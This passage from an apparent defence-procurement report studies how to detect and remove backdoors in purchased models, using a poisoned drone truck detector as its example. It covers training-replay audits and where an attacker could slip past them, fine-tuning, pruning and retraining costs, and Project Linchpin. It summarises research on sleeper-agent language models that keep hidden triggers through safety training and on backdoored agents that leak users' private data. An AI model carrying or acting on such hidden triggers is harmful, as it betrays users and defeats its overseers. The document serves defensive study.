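These errors occurred on particular inputs, without a trigger. The researchers also chose the inputs the model was least sure about, and causing errors on those is probably easier than training a detector to overlook clearly visible trucks. The result still shows that a plausible tolerance can let deliberate changes through. Ordinary testing would not have helped much either. In a separate experiment, a similar attack succeeded on all ten of its targets and lowered accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

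### Replaying parts of the run

To allow a partial replay, the contractor saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and gives the office their hashes. The office chooses which stretches of training to repeat only after it has the hashes. For each stretch, it loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the images listed for that stretch and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The contract must give the office the right to receive the checkpoints and code.

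In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to reduce the amount of replay. They described the problem of a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a checker which data produced a set of weights. Their procedure derives the random order of the training examples from hashes of the dataset. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order, so a developer cannot easily construct a false history that fits a finished model.

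They also found that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. Its loss, a measure of error, drops on examples from the latest stretch of training and later drifts back up. For an example d, they measure

memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

If the developer trained on the listed examples, this number should jump at the next checkpoint. The checker can test for that jump without retraining the model. When run on 1% of the data, the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. In experiments on language models, they detected training histories that combined two separate runs, invented checkpoints, and runs that had skipped some of the listed data.

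Choi and colleagues did not solve the problem of secretly added data. A checker can't measure memorization of photographs it doesn't know about. When the researchers added 5% undeclared data to one stretch of training, the memorization test did not detect it. Retraining that stretch revealed the addition, but a checker has to choose the right stretch. They acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few stretches and cannot spot inserted backdoors. They also warn that the tests may need changes for image models, which are often trained on the same data many times, as the drone's detector is.

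Later researchers focused on this weakness. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, sent the same stretches of training to several cloud companies and looked for results that stood out. When half of the companies planted backdoors, the researchers identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. The method would suit an office without its own GPUs, but it assumes the companies do not collude. When Su and colleagues applied this check to their own attack against a language model, 64% of the chosen errors still succeeded.

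Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, proposed that an auditor repeat each training step soon after the developer performs it, but only for the model's last layers. This check was up to three times faster than the original step, but the auditor needs the same hardware as the developer. In most of the four small language models they tested, it revealed poisoning once about 10% of a batch (the group of examples in one step) was poisoned. The drone engineer's 500 photographs make up only 0.05% of the images, so a batch of 64 would rarely contain more than one of them, and one photograph is less than 2% of the batch.

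He could concentrate his photographs in fewer batches to strengthen their effect. The odds of catching him follow the same formula as random inspection of images. If the office replayed 5% of the run, it would have a 64% chance of hitting at least one of 20 altered stretches, but only a 5% chance if he had altered just one. Concentrated poison is also more likely to cause visible damage. When a quarter of a batch was poisoned in the tests by Seddik and colleagues, the models refused 69% to 88% of requests with the trigger, but also roughly 15% to 46% of ordinary requests, which an acceptance test would reveal.

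Su and colleagues' own method compares gradients, the adjustments that training computes at each step, because tampering shows more clearly in them than in the weights. In the parts of the run they replayed, this check caught every attack they tried. The method added 14.3% to the computing when 5% of the run was replayed. To deter tampering in the rest, they require the developer to put down a deposit, about $490 in their example, and forfeit it if caught. Losing that deposit might stop a company from cutting corners, but it wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service.

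*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents the most ambitious successor, a system that records every training update in a signed chain and replays 1% of them during training. The system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Training a language model with two billion parameters took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory with the system. The buyer can check the finished record on one ordinary processor core.

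The test spread the tampering evenly through the run. By the formula for random checks, replaying 1% of updates would give about a 10% chance of catching an attacker who altered only ten updates. The practical version also depends on a deliberately scrambled program on the developer's machine. It assumes the developer cannot forge or modify that program, but a state-backed insider would have the motive and the skilled help to try.

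### Repeating the whole run

Repeating the whole training run checks every part of it, and if both sides can make their arithmetic match exactly, the auditor doesn't have to allow for small differences in the weights. Srivastava and colleagues got an exact match by having the trainer calculate with extra digits and record which way it rounded in close cases, so that the auditor could round the same way. The weights were identical on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. In Su and colleagues' comparison, checking a run this way added 4.75 times as much computing as their own method did.

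Newer software makes it more practical to repeat a training run exactly. *CertiSum* (2026) reports identical training results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often faster than training in a common 16-bit format. *OPEN-1B* provides software for auditing any step of a language model's pretraining on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system behind DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. The drone contractor would have to choose suitable software before it starts training, so the original contract should require it to do so.

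Choi and colleagues reject repeating the whole training run as a routine check because a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. This objection is persuasive for the largest language models but much weaker for a single vehicle detector. If the contractor's final run used $5,000 of computing, repeating it would cost about the same, plus an engineer's time.

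If the final hashes differ, the two sides can repeatedly halve the range of checkpoints to find where the runs diverged, as with the hash tree for images. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A neutral expert can then repeat only the disputed segment of training. A contractor that refuses to release its code or images could allow the repeat to take place in a facility that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this arrangement for rival countries and concludes that even a partial repeat in such a facility could verify practically all properties of a training run.

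The office must still trust its own laboratory and any software that both sides used. If someone has compromised the training library, both runs could produce weights with the same backdoor, and the hashes would match.

### The swapped file and the dishonest engineer

| Check | Intruder swaps the file before it reaches the depot | Engineer adds 500 unlisted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the weights | Catches it, if the depot checks for the contractor's signature | Misses it, because he signs the altered model |
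| Attestation from the training server | Catches it | Catches it only if he does not control the server and the server hashes everything it reads |
| Protected hardware | Catches it | Catches it, unless he defeats the chip's protection |
| Replay of 5% of the run, with a tolerance | Catches it, because the file does not match the last recorded checkpoint | May miss it, because each batch changes only slightly |
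| Exact repeat of the whole run | Catches it | Catches it, because training on the listed images gives different weights |

The easiest check is enough to detect the swapped file, unless the intruder has stolen the contractor's key. Finding the engineer's photographs takes much more work, and the office has to arrange it before training begins.

Suppose the engineer instead trains a clean model, edits a few of its weights by hand and then signs it. Exactly replaying only the last stretch of training would reveal the edit, with a small fraction of the computation a full repeat needs. But if his 500 photographs are already in the image collection when someone first hashes it, the contractor's run and the office's repeat will produce the same backdoored detector, with the same hash.

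## Fine-tuning the delivered model on clean data

The drone's detector can pass every check of its records and still miss trucks that carry the panel, because the poisoned photographs may have been in the collection before anyone hashed it. The office can respond by training the detector further on images it trusts, in the hope that the new training overwrites the backdoor. The office doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like or who planted it, and it doesn't need the supplier's images.

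Fine-tuning does not require finding the trigger, which is an advantage because a search can fail. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of finished image classifiers. They proved, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, that no efficient inspection can reliably tell the result from a harmlessly altered network. Three published detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers conclude that defenders should work on neutralizing backdoors without first detecting them. Fine-tuning is the simplest way to try this, but when they tested it on their own backdoors, the results ranged from almost complete removal to no effect.

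### The procedure

An engineer loads the delivered weights, runs the detector on small batches of clean images, compares its outputs with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning uses the same method as the contractor's training but starts from a finished model. The engineer must decide how many images to use, which layers to change, how large to make each adjustment, when to stop, and whether to cut parts out of the network first.

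Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned models on clean sets about 1% as large as the original training sets, or between 390 and 730 images. For the drone, 1% would be 10,000 images, which one person could check in about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

A network processes an image in a series of layers. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the last ones turn the result into a label. Training only the last layers is quick and needs few images, but it cannot change a backdoor in the earlier layers. That may help explain why the trigger in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network still did damage on Swedish signs. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites another early attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim trained every layer.

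The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. At a very low rate, the detector barely changes and keeps its backdoor. A very high rate wipes out useful knowledge along with the backdoor, and a few thousand images may not be enough to restore it. The office could try several rates and keep the highest one at which the detector recovers its accuracy on images outside the clean set.

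Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to when to stop fine-tuning. Choudhary and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the clean images, but accuracy had mostly recovered after the first. The attack had cut one network's accuracy at reading house numbers from 94.3% to 85.2%, and a single pass raised it to 92.9%. Another network's accuracy recovered just as quickly, but its backdoor kept working more than 99% of the time. An engineer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the cleaning had worked on both networks.

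The computing for fine-tuning is cheap. If the contractor's 40 passes through a million images cost $5,000, then 20 passes through 10,000 images would cost about $25. The office will spend far more on collecting the clean images and repeating the acceptance test. It also needs the contractual right to modify the weights and must sign the new file itself.

### Why clean images can leave a backdoor in place

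Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights w by the rule

new w = w − η × g.

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the direction in which the detector's average error on the clean images rises fastest. Since g depends only on the clean images, if none of them shows the panel, the average error doesn't include the detector's failure to detect trucks with the panel, and no step is aimed at correcting that failure.

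A toy example shows how complete the insulation can be. Let s be the evidence for a truck, let p be the strength of the panel's pattern in the image, and suppose the network computes

truck score = s − b × max(0, p − 5), with b = 10.

The detector reports a truck when its score, s − b × max(0, p − 5), is above zero. With b = 10, an ordinary truck with s = 20 and p = 1 scores 20. A panel on the truck's roof raises p to 8, so the score drops to 20 − 10 × (8 − 5) = −10 and the detector misses the truck. Removing the backdoor requires bringing b close to zero. But the gradient for b is proportional to max(0, p − 5), which is zero for every image without the panel, so b is still 10 after fine-tuning on a million clean images.

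In real networks, the same units usually help both to recognize trucks and to respond to the trigger, so adjusting them for clean images also disturbs the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as dilution. Clean data does not reinforce the link between the trigger and the response, and training on new subjects can shift the internal patterns on which the link depends. In the paper's tests on language models, several rounds of clean fine-tuning reduced the effectiveness of existing attacks by 50% to 70%. Ordinary backdoors therefore tend to fade, but they may not disappear.

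In 2018 Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed a method called fine-pruning. (Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had helped build the stop-sign backdoor a year earlier.) The engineer runs clean images through the network and removes the units that stay inactive, such as the one that b multiplies in the example, because they may respond only to the trigger. The engineer then fine-tunes what is left.

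Jin and colleagues tested pruning on a network that sorts overhead photographs into 45 kinds of scene. They had given it a backdoor that made it label any picture containing the trigger as a parking lot.

| State of the network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| After pruning | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| After pruning and more clean fine-tuning | 92.4% | 47.6% |

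Pruning made the network nearly useless, and the fine-tuning that repaired it also restored part of the backdoor. Presumably some of the pruned units served both the network's normal task and the backdoor. However, Jin and colleagues had designed this backdoor to become active through clean fine-tuning, so fine-pruning may do better against an ordinary one. Even so, a low attack success rate measured right after pruning can't be treated as final.

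### Image classifiers and speech models

Choudhary and colleagues planted their backdoor in three types of network, each trained on three sets of images. The three types were a small convolutional network, which scans an image with filters; ResNet-18, a deeper and widely used convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The table gives the attack success rate before and after 20 passes of fine-tuning on clean data.

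| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 99.5% → above 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → above 99% |
| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| German traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in ResNet-18 every time, though how much depended on the images. The vision transformer kept at least two-thirds of its original attack success rate. These figures are averages of ten attempts, and the starting rates for traffic signs varied widely between attempts. Some of the remaining attack success did not come from the backdoor, because the same trigger fooled untampered copies of ResNet-18 on 28.6% of house numbers and 11.6% of traffic signs. The 4.9% in the table therefore amounts to full removal.

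The attack in this experiment had changed only the last layers, and Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned those same layers, an advantage that a program office would lack. Even so, fine-tuning left two of the nine backdoors essentially untouched.

The clearest evidence on which clean data to use comes from speech models. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that make a model output a fixed phrase instead of a transcript when a particular person speaks. The trigger voices were those of the actors Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. They then fine-tuned two backdoored models on three sets of clean recordings. The models were Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and Qwen2.5-3B, a language model that accepts audio.

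| Clean recordings | Whisper, Patel | Whisper, Watts | Qwen, Patel | Qwen, Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| A collection unrelated to the attack | 2.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| The collection the attacker drew on, without the target's voice | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| The same collection, with the target's voice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on any clean speech was enough to remove the backdoors from Whisper. In Qwen, the unrelated recordings reduced the average only from 46.5% to 32.5%, and the backdoor tied to Watts's voice barely changed. Adding recordings of the target's voice with correct transcripts to the clean set removed both backdoors from both models. In the toy example, this corresponds to including training data with p above 5, which gives b a gradient.

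Krčo and colleagues had only two voices, so they cannot say why one backdoor was so much harder to remove from Qwen than the other. They regard clean fine-tuning as the clearest defense against their attack, but the image results would not support such a strong endorsement.

### Language models that use tools

The best-known early evidence of persistence came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with hidden triggers and then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), certain behaviors persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger better.

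Later experiments extended this to agents, language models that act by calling software tools or working through websites. Boisvert and colleagues gave agents a backdoor that made them send the user's private information to an outside server, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. In customer-service tasks, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples. For agents that browse the web, they fine-tuned on the dataset they had poisoned earlier, with every poisoned example removed, and the attack still worked 100% of the time.

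These backdoors were unusually strong. Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned 25% or 50% of the models' training data, more than any real supplier could hide. In a separate test of reinforcement learning, they used a more plausible 5%. They rewarded an agent for completing clean tasks, and over three passes its completion rate rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward did not discourage the agent from leaking the data, because it could do so and still complete its task.

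Huang and colleagues found less persistence, but they used a different procedure. The defender first fine-tunes the agent to respond to a trigger the defender has chosen, then trains that response away, hoping to remove the attacker's unknown backdoor with it. In 115 experiments on an eight-billion-parameter model, the first stage alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the rest persisted fully or partly, but the most common outcome among them was rerouting, in which the attacker's trigger set off the behavior the defender had just planted instead of the original one.

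The second stage removed most of what was left. In 35 of the 40 runs that went through both stages, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. When the defender's trigger was of the same general type as the attacker's, such as a place name or a language, the first stage never left the original backdoor fully intact. Attackers could improve their odds by planting several backdoors at once, since the first stage then erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model and found that it behaved normally, but its intermediate layers still carried traces of the trigger.

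These findings revise the lesson of *Sleeper Agents*. Backdoors often persist, but far from always, and whether the same attack survives can depend on the model and the clean data. Rerouting also makes the result harder to check. If the drone office tried the two-stage procedure with a striped roof panel of its own, a tester who looked only for missed trucks might not notice that the attacker's panel now made the detector call trucks buildings. The office would also be deliberately planting a hidden behavior in a military model, and in 3 of the 40 runs the defender's own backdoor still worked 1% or 2% of the time at the end.

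### Backdoors designed with fine-tuning in mind

An attacker who expects the buyer to fine-tune the model can design a backdoor to survive it. Cui and colleagues compared a backdoor of this kind with ordinary ones in language models. In one test, the models went through a few rounds of fine-tuning, starting with clean film reviews, the task the attacker had targeted. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while the durable one's stayed at 100%. Over longer sequences of tasks, the durable backdoor kept more than 99% of its effect, and accuracy on clean inputs held up. Their analysis also suggests that techniques for keeping a model from forgetting old skills, such as mixing earlier training data into the new set, help the backdoor survive. An office that uses these techniques to maintain the detector's accuracy may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

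Other backdoors take effect only after fine-tuning. The attack by Jin and colleagues works when the victim fine-tunes the whole network in the ordinary way, whereas BadBone depends on prompt learning. In the network that sorts overhead photographs, their trigger worked on 0.01% of images before the victim's clean fine-tuning and on 87% afterwards. The attack also worked on a second collection of overhead photographs that the attacker had never used. There, the trigger made a ResNet-50 network label 87% of the pictures of other scenes as parking lots, compared with 40% to 49% for two newer designs.

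The attacker has to guess the victim's task fairly well. When Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the trigger worked 0.04% of the time. But a foreign intelligence service could easily guess that the task is finding vehicles from the air, and there are plenty of public collections of overhead images.

The contractor's fine-tuning of the public model could already have activated such a backdoor in the drone's detector. If it didn't, the office's cleaning run might. The office should therefore test the detector after the last round of training, whoever carries it out, and not rely on an earlier clean result for the pretrained model. The rebound after pruning is another reason to test then. Jin and colleagues also saw a rebound after a cleanup by distillation, in which one model learns from another's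 outputs. The attack success rate was below 4% after the cleanup but rose to as much as 47% with further clean fine-tuning.

### Conditions that favor removal

Fine-tuning removes a backdoor most reliably when the clean data shows the trigger together with the right answer. Fine-tuning on such data removed the voice backdoors from both speech models. Jin and colleagues report a similar result for images. Their backdoor can disappear if the victim's fine-tuning data includes, with correct labels, most of the pictures the attacker poisoned.

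A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the model and train on the reconstruction. CLIP-Inspector, a tool that works this way, flagged all five networks of one type that Jin and colleagues had attacked. It reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%, with 95% accuracy on clean images, but it handles only that type of network. MARTINI, a more general tool, also reconstructs triggers, but the attack worked 81.5% of the time after a later round of clean fine-tuning. A reconstruction probably has to resemble the real trigger closely to be of any use.

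Adding more clean data of the same kind seems to help little. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples did not fix the customer-service agents. The likely reason, based on the formula for g, is that averaging over more images without the trigger still provides no information about the trigger.

It is less clear whether the clean data should resemble the original training data. Fine-tuning Qwen on clean speech weakened its backdoors more when the speech came from the collection the attacker had used than when it was unrelated. But clean web-browsing examples from the original collection had no effect on the agents' backdoors. Those backdoors may have been too strong, because Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned a quarter of the examples.

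The safer architecture depends on the attack, and an office can't choose its detector to suit an attack it hasn't identified. Backdoors written into the weights faded in ResNet-18 but lasted in vision transformers. With the dormant backdoor of Jin and colleagues, however, ResNet-50 was easier to attack than CLIP, which is based on transformers.

### Fine-tuning the drone's detector

The experiments above used classifiers, speech models and language models. The office can apply their general lessons to an object detector, but it can't assume the same percentages will hold. A detector has to locate objects as well as classify them, and fine-tuning may work differently against an attack that makes a truck disappear than against one that changes its label.

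The government's own 300,000 images are the clean data with the best chain of custody, but the contractor has already trained the detector on them for 40 passes. The detector makes few errors on them, so the gradient is small and a few more passes would barely change the weights. Images from later flights would be better, provided the government keeps custody of them and labels them with its own staff.

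The office could also stage photographs by parking a few dozen trucks on a test range, putting tarpaulins, fuel cans, signal markers and panels on their roofs in assorted patterns, and labeling every one as a truck. If one of the panels resembles the attacker's, these images would do what the target's voice did for the speech models. If none does, they may still weaken the model's general association between an odd object on the roof and the absence of a truck. That is a guess, but testing it would take only a day of flying over parked trucks.

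Buying extra images from the original supplier would be easier but riskier. If the dishonest labeler mislabels trucks at his old rate, 500 in 700,000, a supposedly clean set of 10,000 images would contain about seven poisoned ones, and 20 training passes would use them about 140 times in total. The chance of receiving none is less than one in a thousand. Seven would probably be too few to plant a new backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the data for their customer-service agents, 40 examples had no effect and 100 gave a 97% success rate. But keeping an existing backdoor alive may take fewer examples than creating one, because the detector already responds to the trigger and each poisoned image reinforces that response.

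The backdoor may survive fine-tuning even if the supplier dismisses the labeler and every new image is sound. The web-browsing agents were fine-tuned on a perfectly cleaned set from the same source, and their backdoor still worked every time. Changing suppliers might not help either, because the new one could be using the same unnamed labeling firm.

The table for image classifiers, where results ranged from about 3% to above 99%, is the closest evidence for a backdoor that an engineer at the contractor planted by editing the finished weights. The office can at least ask the contractor which type of network the detector uses and expect less from fine-tuning if it is a vision transformer.

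Partial removal may be worth having. Suppose the panel initially hides 90% of the trucks that carry it, and fine-tuning lowers that to 40%. If the detector's misses were independent, a column of ten trucks would have had a 35% chance of passing completely unseen:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%, compared with 0.4^10 ≈ 0.01%.

The misses would not be independent, since the trucks share the same light and the same panel, but the column would be much harder to hide. A single missile launcher would still escape notice four times in ten. For an agent that can transfer money or leak a file, even a low success rate may be enough, because the attacker needs the backdoor to work only once. The office also can't measure either percentage without knowing the trigger. The researchers were able to measure both because they had planted the backdoors.

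Each update that the contractor trains on its own image collection brings back whatever the office's fine-tuning removed. The office therefore has to fine-tune and test every delivery, or persuade the contractor to start from the office's cleaned weights and drop the suspect images.

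## Retraining from scratch in a government facility

The office can stop depending on the contractor's updates if it trains the detector itself. Its engineers discard the delivered weights, start a new network with random weights and train it using images, code and computers that the government controls. This certainly removes any backdoor that existed only in the old weights, such as one an intruder wrote into the finished file, while fine-tuning could not guarantee its removal.

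The new detector can still pick up a backdoor from anything else the office reuses.

| Origin of the backdoor | After retraining from random weights |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the finished weights | Gone |
| The contractor's engineer added unlisted photographs during training | Gone, as long as the photographs are not in the collection the office receives |
| Someone poisoned the supplier's images or labels | Returns if the office trains on the same images |
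| The public pretrained model had a backdoor | Gone if the office replaces that model too; may return if it starts from the same file |
| Someone compromised the training code or library | Returns if the office runs the same code |
| The developer built the backdoor into the network's architecture | Returns if the office copies the design |

Engineers sometimes say they trained a detector "from scratch" when they started only the last layers from random weights and took the rest from a public model. The office's instructions to its laboratory should therefore require random starting weights in every layer.

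### Why the same images bring the backdoor back

Suppose the office retrains the toy network from the fine-tuning example on poisoned images. The network's truck score is s − b × max(0, p − 5), where s is the evidence for a truck and p is the strength of the panel's pattern. At first b is zero, so there is no backdoor. A poisoned photograph shows a truck with s = 20 and p = 8 but is labeled "empty ground". Its score is 20 − 3b, and training raises b until the score falls below zero, at about b = 6.7. Clean images, as before, never change b. A different random start changes the path b takes, but b still ends up high enough to hide the truck.

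Full-sized networks behave the same way. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant backdoors in language models that had all started from random weights. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on data poisoned in six ways, and the attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. A secure building does not prevent a backdoor if the government laboratory trains on the same poisoned images as the contractor.

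The data doesn't have to be perfectly clean, however. A detector that starts from random weights has to learn the link between the panel and the wrong answer from scratch. When Boisvert and colleagues tested customer-service agents, 40 poisoned examples were too few to teach a similar link. If inspectors found 450 of the labeler's 500 photographs before retraining, the 50 they missed might be too few to matter. Nobody has measured how many a vehicle detector needs to learn the link, so the office shouldn't assume that 50 is safe.

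The office could also drop the supplier's 700,000 images and use only the government's 300,000. A model's error rate often falls roughly as a power of the number of training images:

error with n images = error with N images × (N/n)^β.

Assuming the contractor's detector misses 10% of vehicles and β is between 0.2 and 0.3, the smaller collection would raise the miss rate to about 13% or 14%. The office can estimate β for its own detector by training once on 150,000 images and once on 300,000, then comparing the results.

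Training without the public pretrained model may reduce accuracy less than engineers fear. Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár found in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) that object detectors trained from random weights could match pretrained ones if they trained for longer. This held even with about 10,000 labeled photographs, but with 1,000 the detectors trained from random weights did much worse. A collection of 300,000 aerial images is much larger than either set, though aerial images differ from the everyday photographs used in those tests.

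### What it costs

Renting one H100 GPU costs roughly $3 an hour, though the price varies by contract. At that rate, the $5,000 assumed for training the drone's detector buys about 1,700 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on 64 GPUs.

For language models, engineers estimate the computing from a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. An H100 manages perhaps 400 trillion useful operations per second in a large training run, so the job would take 4.4 million GPU-hours and cost $13 million. Meta reported 7 million GPU-hours for its Llama 3.1 model of that size, which would cost $21 million. The gap is a reminder that the rule leaves out a good deal of real work.

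Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes far more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. On the same assumptions, that comes to 350 million GPU-hours and about $1 billion, and newer models have probably needed more.

| | Drone's detector | Language model with 70 billion parameters | Frontier language model |
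|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for one run | $5,000 | $13–21 million | About $1 billion |
| Time on the machines | A day on 64 GPUs | Six to ten weeks on 4,000 GPUs | Five months on 100,000 GPUs |
| Data | A million images; about $500,000 to label them again | 15 trillion tokens of text, plus examples that people write or grade | At least as much text, and private examples the developer won't share |
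| Staff | Three engineers for three months, about $190,000 | Thirty people for a year, about $12 million | Several hundred specialists |
| Likely loss of performance | Small, with enough clean images | Probably noticeable against the best commercial model of that size | Large |

The labeling figure is based on 30 seconds per image and $60 an hour for vetted staff. The staffing figures are guesses that use $250,000 a year for a detector engineer and $400,000 for a language-model specialist. The computing figures each cover a single successful run, and engineers usually need several trial runs first. Even with ten runs, the detector's computing would cost $50,000, a tenth of the labeling cost.

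Retraining a detector from scratch is affordable, and most of the money goes into making the data trustworthy. Retraining probably becomes impractical for a single program office at some size below the 70-billion-parameter model. The Department could pay for one such model and share it among many programs. But one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 working years to read the 15 trillion tokens of training text, so no staff could read it all. The government would also have to collect the text from the same web pages that attackers can reach.

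To retrain a frontier model, the government would also need the vendor's data, training methods and people. Without the vendor's full cooperation it would get a weaker model, and with it, the government could achieve more by watching the vendor's own training run. Retraining would miss the Department's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release, because the training run alone takes longer.

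Every retrained model also has to go through approval again. According to Courtney, Army permission to run an AI system on the main network doesn't extend to devices in the field, which need a separate assessment for each setting.

### Project Linchpin

The US Army's Project Linchpin is the best-documented attempt to build a trusted place to train military models. It began in an intelligence office that was developing Titan, a system that combines information from many sensors. Titan's requirements called for AI, but Col. Chris Anderson, the project manager, had no way to acquire it. As he recalled in Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*, his engineers proposed an AI pipeline, and the idea grew to cover the whole Army. Project Linchpin went from concept to program in about a year.

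*Project Linchpin* (Patel and Anderson, 2024), an official briefing from April of that year, described a chain that started with government-held data and trusted labelers, passed through a secure training environment, and reached a verification stage that included "Trojan management". Much of this was still a plan, although labeling had begun through a partnership with the Pentagon's chief AI office and had produced more than a million labels. The briefing listed cloud storage and computing, which training requires, as a need that was "Highly Desired!"

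That same month Young Bang, the acquisition official who had dropped the AI bill of materials, told reporters that it is easier to keep out poisoned data and trojans if the developer works in an environment that the Army or the Department owns. He also told DefenseScoop (2024) that the Army was writing a framework to reduce risks such as data poisoning. By August the draft listed about 30 types of risk or attack and 60 controls, and the Army had asked companies to find the gaps.

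But Linchpin was mainly a plan to build on models developed by industry rather than start from random weights. Breaking Defense quoted Bang as expecting industry to "do algorithm development better than us", with the Army perhaps doing "additional training" on military data. In European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025), Sek Chai, whose company Latent AI has worked with the project, similarly said that developers could do most of the work on a model beforehand and leave whatever needs a clearance to government infrastructure. Such training is closer to fine-tuning than to retraining from scratch, and a backdoor already in a vendor's weights can survive it, however secure the facility.

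The Army expected Linchpin to be fully funded in 2026. Executive Gov reported that the Army awarded nearly $10 million to five small companies in fiscal 2024, with $45 million in awards expected by fiscal 2025. Much of the visible work in 2025 concerned data. In February the Army asked industry for ideas (Lyons-Burt, 2025, *Army Seeks Input for Project Linchpin AI Modeling, Simulation*). In September it chose six winners in a contest, run with Linchpin, for tools that automatically check and prepare training data (Hepburn, 2025, *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*).

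The emphasis on data was sensible. Alan Shark of George Mason University told European Security & Defence that the Army's sensor data had long been siloed, unlabeled or "dirty", and that the service had too few specialists of its own and relied heavily on contractors. If contractors staff the government's training facility, a dishonest engineer could work there too. Bradley Boyd of the Hoover Institution pointed out that military networks cannot reliably send software updates to devices in the field. A drone might therefore keep flying with the old weights long after the laboratory had replaced them.

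*Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported in October that the Army would fold Linchpin into Next Generation Command and Control, the service's new battlefield network. Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney said that it would probably get a new name, but "I don't see the Army walking away from that capability." Two months later, *Major reorganization for PEO C3N supports Army approach to Next Generation Command* (Weaver-Folami, 2025) announced a project office for data and AI within the network program, without mentioning Linchpin. Anderson, who oversaw Linchpin in his previous post (U.S. Army, *PM IS&A welcomes new project manager*), heads the office.

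The new program takes a different approach to retraining. Joe Welch, a senior Army acquisition official, said in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) that he wanted "model developers and Soldiers" to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge", meaning close to the fighting. This helps a unit adapt quickly if, for example, the enemy repaints its trucks. But it also spreads training over many places, and each unit that fine-tunes the drone's detector creates a new weights file that someone has to sign and test. The unit trains on images collected where the enemy may have staged the scene.

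In April 2026, Courtney still described Linchpin as a current project that "aims to" provide shared cloud infrastructure for developing models, and said it had trouble fitting into the Army's existing networks. A separate effort, Project ARIA, grew out of an exercise with about 20 companies. It includes a "model armory" to supply soldiers with AI tools, according to Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). The Army has not publicly explained how the armory relates to Linchpin, or reported using Linchpin to rebuild a contractor's model from random weights.

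The Navy has some of the same resources. Courtney describes the Forge, a government-owned software factory for warships that is also meant to support AI, and a Navy prize contest that let companies use government datasets inside a Navy software environment. The Forge and that environment could both host retraining, but they were built for maritime systems, so other services would have to re-engineer much of what they produced. NATO took the simpler course of buying a finished product. In March 2025 it completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, the American company that had taken over Google's work on Project Maven.

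### Distillation

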